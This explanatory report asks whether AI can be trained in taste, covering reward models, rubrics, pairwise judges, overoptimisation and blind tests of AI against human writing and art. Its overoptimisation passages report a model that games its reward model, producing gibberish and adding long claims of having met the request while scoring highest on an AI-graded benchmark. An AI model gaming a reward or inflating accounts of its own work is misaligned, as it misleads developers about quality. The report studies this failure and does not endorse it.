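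The model in this example learns from her judgements, not her cooking, so her ability as a cook doesn't limit it. Cunningham calls what it learns "tacit knowledge", and reward models rely on the same idea. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and raters then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that the human writers may not have been trying to produce what the raters were asked to reward.

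This seems the most promising of the five mechanisms for work judged by taste, but the diner's scores are useful only for predicting how much she would like soups similar to those she has tasted. They can't be used to predict whether she would enjoy a soup with ten lemons in it, or one with an ingredient she has never tried.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Even a model that is no better than its teachers on average can make many attempts and keep the best one. If the quality of its attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, better than roughly 99% of ordinary attempts.

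Getting the full gain from picking the best of many attempts requires somebody who can identify it. If the selector's scores have a correlation of *ρ* with true quality, and both follow a bell curve, the expected gain is *ρ* times what a perfect selector would get. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 attempts is on average only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, which is better than about 89% of ordinary attempts.

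| Number of attempts | Gain with perfect selection | Gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

Suppose a model's typical logo is 1.5 standard deviations worse than a good designer's finished one. A perfect selector choosing from 100 attempts would pick a logo 1 standard deviation better than the designer's, but the weaker selector's pick would still be slightly worse. More attempts are a poor substitute for better judgement, because the weaker selector would need about two million logos to match a perfect selector's pick from 100.

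A correlation of 0.5 is a realistic figure. Under the same assumptions, a selector picks the better of two attempts with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*) / π

which is 67% when *ρ* is 0.5. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built a selector for prose that agreed with professional writers 66% of the time. They trained it on about 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and the versions that expert writers had made by editing them.

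To test the selector, the researchers had AI models write 100 short pieces of fiction, non-fiction and marketing. Other models, trained on the experts' edits, then produced 20 revisions of each piece. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a random revision and the revision the selector scored highest, all written by AI. The average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random revision and 1.58 for the selected one (1 is best). So choosing well among the revisions improved the writing more than revising it did. The researchers still thought the results were far below expert quality.

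*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 16 AI stories for each of about 100 prompts. People ranked the stories, and the researchers compared the story their own selector chose with those other AI judges chose. People ranked the selector's choice below the other judges' choices in fewer than 30% of cases. This too shows that selection can improve AI writing, but not that the best of 16 stories would beat a good author's.

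### Is good work easier to recognise than to make?

Selection works best when judging is easier than making, as it is for many kinds of work. Most people who enjoy a good soufflé couldn't bake one, and a client who can't draw may know at once which of three logos she wants. Psychologists have long found a similar gap in memory, with people better at recognising a word they saw earlier than at recalling it.

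But there are counterexamples, because a maker often knows things that the finished work doesn't reveal. A cook who puts no nuts in a soup knows it has none, while a guest with an allergy can't safely find out by tasting. A chairmaker knows whether the wood was dry, but the buyer may learn it only after several winters. In mathematics, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to tell how many prime factors it has.

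One reply is that a selector doesn't have to judge every attempt correctly. The guest can refuse any soup that comes without a list of ingredients, and the client can send back every logo she is unsure about. This works as long as some attempts are clearly good. But people are unsure about new and strange work as well as bad work, so a cautious selector may reject both, as many of the first reviewers of *Moby-Dick* would have rejected that novel.

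Human judges are also better at spotting faults than at ranking good work, as Hodgson found with wine. Selection can therefore remove soups with burnt onions fairly easily, but it should help less in choosing between two excellent soups.

AI models have sometimes been better at producing work than at judging it. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested several on 4,729 comparisons of writing, and most did little better than chance unless they had special training. OpenAI's o1 matched experts' choices on 69% of pairs written entirely by people, but on only 26% in one set that paired human writing with AI writing. It seems to have had some ability to judge writing, but a strong bias toward AI prose. A model also chose an AI-written passage over one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature.

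Special training helps, but a selector can score well partly by noticing which passage a person wrote. A commercial program designed to detect AI text scored 65% on the same comparisons, higher than every model without special training, though it did no better than chance when both passages came from the same kind of author. Noticing human writing is little help in choosing among 100 passages that all came from the same AI.

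Xia and colleagues asked AI judges to pick the preferred story out of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, and the selector they trained was right 75% of the time. Existing judges did worse when a person had written the preferred story. In most cases, though, AI models had ranked the stories first and people had only checked the ranking, so the scores may partly measure agreement with other AI models.

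There is some evidence that a model can keep its taste through training that makes its own writing duller. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two families of small language models from pretraining to their finished versions, using 1,389 very short stories that the models wrote at different stages. The later stages of training made the stories more predictable but barely shifted the models' preferences towards predictable writing when they acted as judges. If larger models behave the same way, a model could write many varied stories and pick out better ones than it would normally produce. However, a model that is open to unpredictable writing doesn't necessarily have good taste.

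In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), Cunningham argues that language models trained on human judgement have rarely gone beyond human experts, while those trained against real-world results can make discoveries. Asking the first kind of model the same question a thousand times mostly yields the same expert opinion, but a model with a good verifier can keep searching and improving. He suggests that a good enough verifier of human preferences would make very high-quality films possible. But a judge that picks the wrong short story one time in four would probably struggle to find the best of a thousand films.

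## How can AI be trained on work that no program can grade?

Without a good verifier of human preferences, developers can build a substitute, or they can train on tasks that a program can check and hope that the skill carries over. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner says the outlook depends on where else, beyond mathematics and programming, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how far gains in those graded areas carry over to other tasks. If they carry over far enough, a model could become good at design by training on mathematics, without anyone grading its designs.

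### Do gains on checkable tasks spread?

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked for this kind of spillover in two ways. They first took 18 published models that other developers had improved by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics or code, and compared each with its version before that training. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which meant law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

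Results varied widely around those averages. One coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere, while eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own field. The models also differed in size, data and training method, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model with identical settings. Each copy practised on 40,000 problems from a different field, either mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning. Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own field. Practice in mathematics helped with code, but the mathematics and code copies both got worse at the knowledge questions. The knowledge copy got better at mathematics and, oddly, worse at the kind of question it had practised.

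This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that training AI on algebra will make it good at design. But the trained model was very small, and most of the law and medicine questions in these benchmarks have a definite answer, so they are very different from designing a logo.

*Where and What to Reward?* reports results that are a little more hopeful for conversation, but checkable practice couldn't replace a reward model there. Training the main model on mathematics with a verifier raised its win rate against a fixed opponent in open-ended chat from 4.3% to 29.9%, although part of the gain may have come from learning to give a proper answer at all. Training it on chat with a reward model raised the rate to 61.2%, while a similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached only 30.3%.

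Skill transferred much better in the other direction, from chat to mathematics. The chat-trained model was given no correct answers during this training, yet it solved 79.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for the model trained on mathematics. AI models judged the conversations. Neither study tested fiction or design.

Toner guesses that automatic grading will cover only a small share of what people want from AI, but that the skills AI learns from it will carry over well enough for developers to train other work with small, hand-made sets of examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands per field. For work judged by taste, someone would still have to decide which examples are good.

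Her other question is easy to misread, because a task can be easy to grade without having one right answer. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must have fourteen lines and never use the letter *e* has many right answers, and a program can check any of them instantly. But the program can't measure how good the poem is, so developers need another way to grade quality.

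### Learning a score from people's choices

The most established substitute is the reward model. Developers usually build and use one as follows:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers collect many such choices.
2. They take a language model and change its output from words to a single number, the score.
3. They adjust this model so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer the person picked, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
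4. The finished reward model scores new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the original language model to score higher.

In step 3, the error for each comparison is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the chosen answer scored 1 point higher than the other, *P* is 73% and the error is 0.31. If it scored 1 point lower, *P* is 27% and the error is 1.31, so the adjustment is larger.

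In step 4, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

average score − *β* × KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the original's, and is zero when they are identical. A larger *β* keeps the trained model closer to the original.

Reward models need many comparisons to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models of every size they tried did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

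The choices a reward model learns from also have to be about the kind of work it will grade. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two published reward models that were right about 94–95% of the time on a general benchmark. On pairs of Chinese creative writing and everyday copy, the same models were right only 54–57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The team's own reward model, trained on about 200,000 comparisons, 30,000 of them about writing, reached only 63–65%. Some of the remaining errors may reflect disagreement among the people who made the choices.

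### Breaking a judgement into parts

Unlike a reward model, which gives a score without a reason, a rubric states the reasons in advance. Teachers used rubrics long before AI developers did. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI research moved from single overall verdicts to separate scores for each quality, and then to lists of yes-or-no questions.

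With a yes-or-no list, the usual reward is a weighted share of the criteria that the work meets:

reward = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

Here *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

As an example, a café might ask for a short menu description of its leek and potato soup. Here are two attempts:

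- **A:** "Leek and potato soup, made each morning with leeks from Hill Farm. Served hot with a slice of brown bread."
- **B:** "Leek and potato soup. Leeks from Hill Farm. Contains milk."

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the soup | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Warns that it contains milk | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a detail particular to this café | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Has no more than 30 words | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
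| Sounds inviting | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids stock phrases such as "bursting with flavour" | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total out of 4.6 | | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Reward | | 0.78 | 0.93 |

B wins, although most customers would probably find A more appetising. The café could give more weight to sounding inviting, but judges are most likely to disagree on that criterion. A's writer can also reach the maximum score of 1 just by adding "Contains milk", and the rubric can't reward any improvement after that.

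Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on about 20,000 questions in medicine and a similar number in science. An AI model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a good reference answer as a guide. A small model wrote 16 answers to each question, and another AI model graded them against these criteria. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's simple ratings from 1 to 10.

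In that best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better than the formula of adding up fixed weights. Criteria written for each question also worked better than a single generic list for every question.

The reference answers also mattered. In a separate test, the trained model scored 35.9% with rubrics whose writer had seen a reference answer, 32.0% with rubrics whose writer hadn't, and 34.8% with human-written rubrics. This limits what the result implies for taste, because a question about drug doses usually has a good reference answer, while a request for a short story has thousands of good answers that share almost nothing. Another limitation is that an AI model did the final grading.

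### Asking which of two is better

People often find it easier to compare two pieces of writing than to mark one out of ten, and the same may be true of AI judges. In Writing-Zero, a judge model reads a request and two texts, writes principles that suit the request, criticises both texts, and scores each from 0 to 10. A program can grade the judge during training by checking whether the higher score went to the text that a person had preferred. Jia and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders, because a model that produced its first examples had favoured whichever text came first about 60% of the time.

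To train the writer, a program collects several of the writer's texts for each request, typically 16, and picks one at random as the reference. The judge compares each of the others with the reference, and a text scores +1 if it is better and −1 if it isn't. Since the reference always comes from the current writer, it gets harder to beat as the writer improves. The program skips requests where nearly every text won or nearly every text lost, because the writer learns little from them.

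For comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model with an ordinary reward model that gave each text a single score. The trained model's writing turned into gibberish, and it added long passages explaining how well it had met the request. Yet on a public writing benchmark, where an AI model also does the grading, it scored 8.87, the highest of any model in the study. The model trained on pairs scored 8.29.

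People then judged a second model, which Jia and colleagues had first taught from examples of writing and then trained on pairs. Across 166 requests, the judges rated its work better than its starting model's in 47 cases, about the same in 106 and worse in 13. Compared with a version trained with single scores, its work was rated better in 28 cases, about the same in 120 and worse in 18, a difference that could be chance.

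Strangely, the pairwise judge was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on test pairs of creative writing, at 57.5% against 64.7%. Accuracy on ordinary texts seems to be a poor guide to how well a judge works in training, where the writer keeps producing texts unlike those the judge learned from. However, the two writers were also trained with different algorithms, so the judge may not explain the whole difference between them.

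Comparisons and rubrics can also be combined. The Alibaba team's later system, described in *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), first lists how two answers differ and then writes criteria for that pair. The judge rates the difference on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program takes the weighted average. Ordinary programs check clear-cut requirements, such as length. For the two soup descriptions, the rubric could cover the milk warning and the tone but leave out the farm, which both descriptions mention.

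### Rewards from customers

Developers could also skip the judge and base the reward on what happens when people use the work. Toner suggests that an AI agent could ask its users to mark each finished task with a tick or a cross, and that developers could train the next version on the answers. A restaurant could count repeat orders, and a publisher could count sales. Silver and Sutton favour this kind of reward.

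But each outcome carries little information. A café might want to know whether a new recipe raises the share of first-time customers who return within a month from 40% to 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, it would need about 9,500 customers for each recipe. With 100 new customers a day, it would take more than six months to test one recipe change. A busy website could show two versions of a page to that many visitors in an afternoon, so rewards of this kind suit web design much better than cooking.

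Sales depend on price, location and habit as well as quality. A bakery that trained a model on repeat orders might end up with sweeter cakes, whether or not customers thought they were better.

Some companies already use people's reactions. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI 'good enough' taste* describes Pickford, a startup whose films change in real time. A person writes the screenplay and creates the characters, and an AI system redirects the story within set limits according to how the audience responds. After each screening, staff watch video of it and give the model feedback, so people still interpret the reactions.

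### When the score rises and the quality falls

Reward models, rubrics and sales figures are all proxies for quality. *Overoptimisation* means training an AI so hard to score well on a proxy that the quality of its work stops improving or gets worse. The gibberish in Writing-Zero is an extreme case.

Gao and colleagues measured how this happens. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of *n* answers and, separately, to train a language model by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. As they optimized more strongly for the smaller models' scores, those scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and later fell.

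Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best of *n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

*R* is the gain in gold score, and *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from what the original model would produce. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model, and this *β* is not the penalty used in training. Roughly, *α* measures how fast quality rises at first, and *β* measures how strongly the errors then reduce it.

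For the best of *n*, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. With invented values of *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.15, the peak comes at *d* = 2:

| Number of answers to choose from | *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.45 |
| About 150 | 2 | 0.60 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.45 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 answers gives a result no better than choosing from six.

Random errors alone wouldn't cause such a fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of any rise in the score is real, so pushing the score higher would still improve the work. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse at the extremes. For example, people might prefer menu descriptions with one vivid adjective to those with none, and a reward model could learn that more adjectives are always better. It would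 then give its highest score to a description like "creamy, silky, velvety, golden, dreamy soup", which readers would dislike.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. In this experiment, a KL penalty helped only in the way that stopping earlier would have. The study is limited because its gold judge was a model, so the curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's. People's tastes could diverge from the reward model's scores earlier or later than the gold judge's scores did.

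*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that quality, measured by GPT-4's preferences, followed nearly the same curve even in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers didn't prevent the fall in quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it makes sense to push with a given amount of data. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

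*σ* √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

*M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and *σ* is how much quality varies between answers. The fraction *p* reflects how many of the compared answers are relevant to a given request. Once *K* is larger than the logarithm, increasing *K* further can't raise this limit on the developer's gain and risks overoptimisation. The logarithm grows so slowly that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

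The rule closely fitted the results of the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, although a large reward model again judged the comparisons in place of people. The rule also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing their quality. It doesn't apply in the same way to a developer who keeps asking people about the model's newest and best work.

### Changing the target before it wears out

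In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid overoptimisation by changing the reward during training. When they trained small models to write stories using one criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. So they added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half, which keeps the model from forgetting them.

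The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each request, the model writes eight stories, and the judge compares every pair on each active criterion. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. This method works only if the model can recognise a better story than it usually writes. To check this, Motwani and colleagues had the model pick the best of several of its own stories, and GPT-5.2 rated the chosen story above a typical one more than half the time.

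Training against a fixed rubric stopped helping after a few hundred steps, while training against a changing one kept helping for more than 1,000. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of texts. In 70.5% of their comparisons, they preferred the trained model's text to the original model's. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs.

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), a second writing project, builds a separate rubric for each request. An AI model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges those that overlap into about 5 to 8, and describes each level of success. The writing model receives the rubric before it starts, and a judge model uses the same rubric to score the result. Four human experts scored the work without knowing which model had produced it. After training, the smaller model's average rose from 0.546 to 0.708 out of 1, and the larger one's from 0.592 to 0.741.

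| Model | People's verdict | AI judges' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, second model | Better than before in 47 cases, same in 106, worse in 13 | 8.56 to 8.68 out of 10 |
| Motwani and colleagues | Preferred to the original in 70.5% of comparisons | Preferred in 59–74%, depending on the judge and test |
| Zhao and colleagues, larger model | 0.592 to 0.741 out of 1 | 0.713 to 0.871 out of 1 |

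In all three projects, people confirmed that the writing had improved, which is stronger evidence than AI judgements. But they were comparing AI models with each other. The model that Motwani and colleagues trained was also small, and with GPT-5.2 as the judge, it still lost 72% of comparisons with a model about three and a half times its size that hadn't had this training. These methods can clearly improve a weak model's writing, but the experiments don't show whether they can improve the strongest models or make any model write better than a good human author.

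Other researchers are trying to improve the judge. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) aims to learn a reward that recognises expert writing, on the grounds that models optimised without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text.

### Companies that sell taste

Leading laboratories usually publish little about how they train new products, as Toner notes, so most public detail about training AI in taste comes from their suppliers. Surge, which helps laboratories refine their models, pays poets and other published writers to compare and comment on AI writing, according to Fast Company. Taste Labs has raised $18.5 million to collect experts' judgements, starting with design. Contra, the freelance network behind the benchmark of professional designers' opinions, now has a division that sells its members' feedback on AI work.

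Other companies train models for their own products. Figma, which makes design software, collects examples that its designers consider "great" or "good". Krea, which makes image and video generators, has gathered millions of references for things like camera angles and building materials. It also gets feedback from the architecture firm Henning Larsen.

Expert judgement is expensive. Contra's chief executive, Ben Huffman, says that leading creatives earn about $50 to $250 an hour for this work. If a comparison takes five minutes, 100,000 of them would cost between $0.4 million and $2.1 million. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, raising the greatest possible gain by a tenth from its level at 100,000 comparisons would take more than a million comparisons and cost very roughly $5 million to $25 million. A large laboratory could afford that for web design, but perhaps not for every kind of chair,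 soup and short story.

Somebody also has to decide whose taste counts. Nick Heiner of Surge explains that the company can change which experts it hires, how it words their instructions and how much weight each opinion gets. It may also have a second group review the first, and can demote people whose reviews are poor. He says the result depends on the managers' taste as well as the experts'. Good designers still disagree about a logo, but the company settles the matter privately, and the model's users then all get the same answer. Fast Company reports that the look of Claude Design, a tool Anthropic launched in April 2026, is already spreading across the internet, which could soon make that look seem stale.

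### Can human taste lead beyond human taste?

Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, thinks models with taste are inevitable and will arrive very soon. Huffman thinks AI will never make anything truly tasteful and new, because models "just don't have a pulse". Both men have a commercial interest in the question, and neither remark is much of an argument, but there are good arguments on each side.

The best reason to think AI can surpass people is that people can reward work they couldn't make themselves. A judge only has to notice which of two similar things is slightly better, and many small improvements can add up to a large one. For centuries, rose breeders bred from the seedlings they liked best, and they ended up with flowers that nobody could have designed at the start. The model that Motwani and colleagues trained improved in a similar way, with only an earlier version of itself as the judge.

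The strongest objection is that the reward model's errors add up too. A reward model learns from existing work, so it is least reliable about work better than anything it has seen, which is the work it would need to judge well for AI to surpass humans. Breeders looked at real roses in every generation, while training with a reward model can run for thousands of steps without a person checking the result. In Go, the rules determined the winner correctly however good the players became, but human judges become less consistent when both pieces of work are excellent, so the training signal weakens just as the model gets close to the best people.

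Fresh human judgements can answer much of this objection, provided that people can judge the new work, which seems likely for soup. A developer could give each new batch to new diners and correct the reward model before its errors grew large. An AI trained this way might well make soup that people enjoy more than any chef's, if there is enough room for improvement. The idea of going beyond human taste hardly makes sense for soup, because a soup is good only if someone enjoys it.

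Novels are harder, because a novel can be better than its first readers think. A model trained on the choices of readers in 1851 would probably have learned not to write books like *Moby-Dick*, no matter how many readers its developers had asked.

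## What do blind comparisons show in writing, pictures and music?

There are far more blind comparisons of AI and human work in writing, pictures and music than in cooking or craft, because a researcher can send the same poem, picture or song to thousands of people over the internet. In most of these studies, researchers test either whether people can tell which work is AI-made or which work they prefer. The two results can differ, because people may easily spot the AI's work and still like it more.

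In experiments that Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published in 2024, 1,634 people read a mix of AI poems and poems by famous poets and often took the AI poems for human work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Verse Tops Human Poetry in Reader Study, Rattling Creative Markets*. Chen and colleagues reanalysed a second experiment, in which 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them. The raters gave the five poems by ChatGPT 3.5 higher ratings than the five by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky.

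These readers were not poetry experts, and ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand on a first reading than Chaucer's or Eliot's. The result shows what casual readers enjoy in a few minutes, but it is little evidence that ChatGPT 3.5 was a better poet than Shakespeare.

### Trained writers against AI models

The most informative study of prose, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), used both expert and general readers. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what to include. They had no time limit and earned $75 a passage.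 GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 general readers with college degrees. They saw two unlabelled passages, one human and one AI, and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation.

The researchers then repeated the test with *fine-tuned* models, which have extra training on a narrow set of examples. For 30 of the authors, all living, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the copy to write the passage from the description. They left out the passages used in the test.

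| Share of comparisons won by AI | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, according to trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written, according to general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer in style, according to trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer in style, according to general readers | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Their ratio divides the AI passage's odds of being chosen by the human passage's odds, so a win rate *w* gives

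odds ratio = (*w* / (1 − *w*))²

The trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for the fine-tuned models' style therefore means a win rate of 74%. Their odds ratio for quality was 1.87, which means a win rate of 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. This is a modest lead, though it reverses the earlier result of 27%.

The trained writers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.41 for the prompted models' passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among general readers. With a win rate of 58%, agreement of 0.67 means that two trained writers picked the same passage about 84% of the time. So they mostly agreed that the AI had clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others, rather than being nearly indifferent between AI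 and human writing.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), examined the reasons judges gave. General readers tended to mention flow and clarity. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and whether the imagery served the meaning. This difference helps explain why the two groups disagreed about the prompted models, which write clearly but often in clichés.

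The companion paper reports different figures for the experts, probably because it counts the majority verdict of the three experts who judged each pair. By that paper's figures, the experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% after it.

The comparison favoured the fine-tuned models because they had been trained on this exact task with everything the author had published, while the human writers had 20 samples and whatever they remembered from their own reading. The writers were also imitating somebody else's voice, which their training hadn't prepared them to do. The 58% comes from only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones. Still, the models were from 2024, and fine-tuning them and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

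### Newer tests of short fiction

In March 2026, the *New York Times* published a quiz in which readers chose between unlabelled human and AI passages. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI's text, Chakrabarty and colleagues report. With so many readers, chance can't explain the result, but the choice of passages could. mleddy, a blogger who took the quiz, noted in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that it had only five pairs and that the AI model Claude had chosen the human passages before writing its own versions. Another critic, in *hot take problems with ai prose*, objected that the quiz called a Cormac McCarthy line clunky when it was perhaps the strongest sentence in any of the passages.

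Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six complete short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes (described in the press summary *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*). The researchers sometimes labeled the author falsely to separate the effect of the story from the effect of the label. Readers found the AI stories more absorbing and rated them higher for quality. The preference was particularly strong when they wrongly believed that a person had written the story, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026).

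The Villanova team also asked people to read two stories on the same theme and pick the one written by a human. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that they were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another. Guessing would give 50%, so the 40% score suggests that readers noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Familiarity with fiction didn't help, though experience with AI did.

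*The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) reports the test with the best-known authors. Lawrence and three other fantasy novelists, including Robin Hobb, each wrote a very short story about a demon. The four have sold about 15 million books between them. Visitors to Lawrence's blog read their stories and four by ChatGPT, and on average did no better than chance at telling which were which. They rated the AI's stories higher on average, and their favourite was one of ChatGPT's. In a similar test two years earlier, the human authors had done better overall.

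Lawrence warns that the test wasn't rigorous. Votes fell from about 3,000 on the first story to 1,129 on the last, and all four authors normally write long novels. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers* argues that the human stories were weak. The result is better evidence of how novelists perform in an unfamiliar form than of how the best writers of very short fiction would perform.

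### Does the quality hold over a whole novel?

Lawrence chose very short stories because he thought AI would do best at them. In a post two days earlier, he described an AI-written book that wasn't terrible page by page but was awful as a whole, because it repeated itself and lost the plot (Lawrence, 2025). FlowingData (2026) makes a similar point about the short passages in the *New York Times* quiz, which don't require a writer to stay coherent for long.

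Research on longer stories supports this, although much of it concerns older models. *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of contradictions in AI fiction, cites earlier findings that stories become less coherent as they get longer. By September 2026, AI systems could produce complete stories as long as a typical novel. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) tests methods for writing stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words with recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. But AI models did the judging, and the experiments measure contradictions and writing quality but don't compare the stories with human novels. They also score only stories that the system finished at roughly the right length, so failed attempts don't lower the average.

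*Spoiler Alert* (2026) compares AI storytelling with strong human work, using an automatic measure of tension based on how often predictions about the plot turn out wrong. Short stories from the *New Yorker* scored higher than every other group, among both shorter and longer stories. The measure can't replace a reader, because a plot that makes no sense is also hard to predict. The test also didn't include anything as long as a novel.

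One case outside the laboratory suggests that readers may tolerate a good deal of AI prose in a book. Hachette bought a self-published horror novel, *Shy Girl*, and released it in Britain, then withdrew it after readers complained that it sounded like AI. The Spectator Australia reports that Pangram, a program that detects AI text, assessed the book as 78% AI-generated. The author blames an editor. The novel still averaged 3.5 stars out of 5 on the review site Goodreads. That is a passable score for a genre novel, but people choose which books to read and review, and it is unclear how much a person revised this one.

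The blind tests show that AI can compete with professional writers over a page or a very short story. They don't show whether today's models can do so over a novel, and the evidence about coherence suggests that this is considerably harder.

### Liking a picture and recognising its maker

In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues paired 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with 50 images in similar styles by DALL-E 2, a 2022 model. One group of 127 students, who didn't know that AI was involved, chose the picture they liked more in each pair. A separate group of 137 students tried to pick the AI's picture.

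The first group preferred the AI images and the second group correctly identified them, both more often than chance would explain. The pairs in which people most preferred the AI image also tended to be the ones in which it was easiest to spot (correlation 0.42), so the features that gave the AI images away seem to have been part of their appeal. If the researchers had asked only whether people could tell the difference, they might have concluded that AI still fell short of human painters.

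The students saw each picture at only 200 by 200 pixels, which hides brushwork and fine detail. Their interest in and knowledge of art made no measurable difference, but the group didn't include professional artists or critics. People in the much larger online test that Chen and colleagues analysed slightly preferred AI-made pictures, which made up 55.6% of their favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures they judged.

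A different task gave the opposite result. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues (2026) showed abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people, who each imagined pictures based on them and drew one. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, made pictures from the same shapes. 255 people rated the unlabelled pictures for originality, beauty and other qualities. The artists scored highest, followed by the non-artists. The AI roughly matched the non-artists when the researchers included a person's idea in its instructions, and came last when they didn't.

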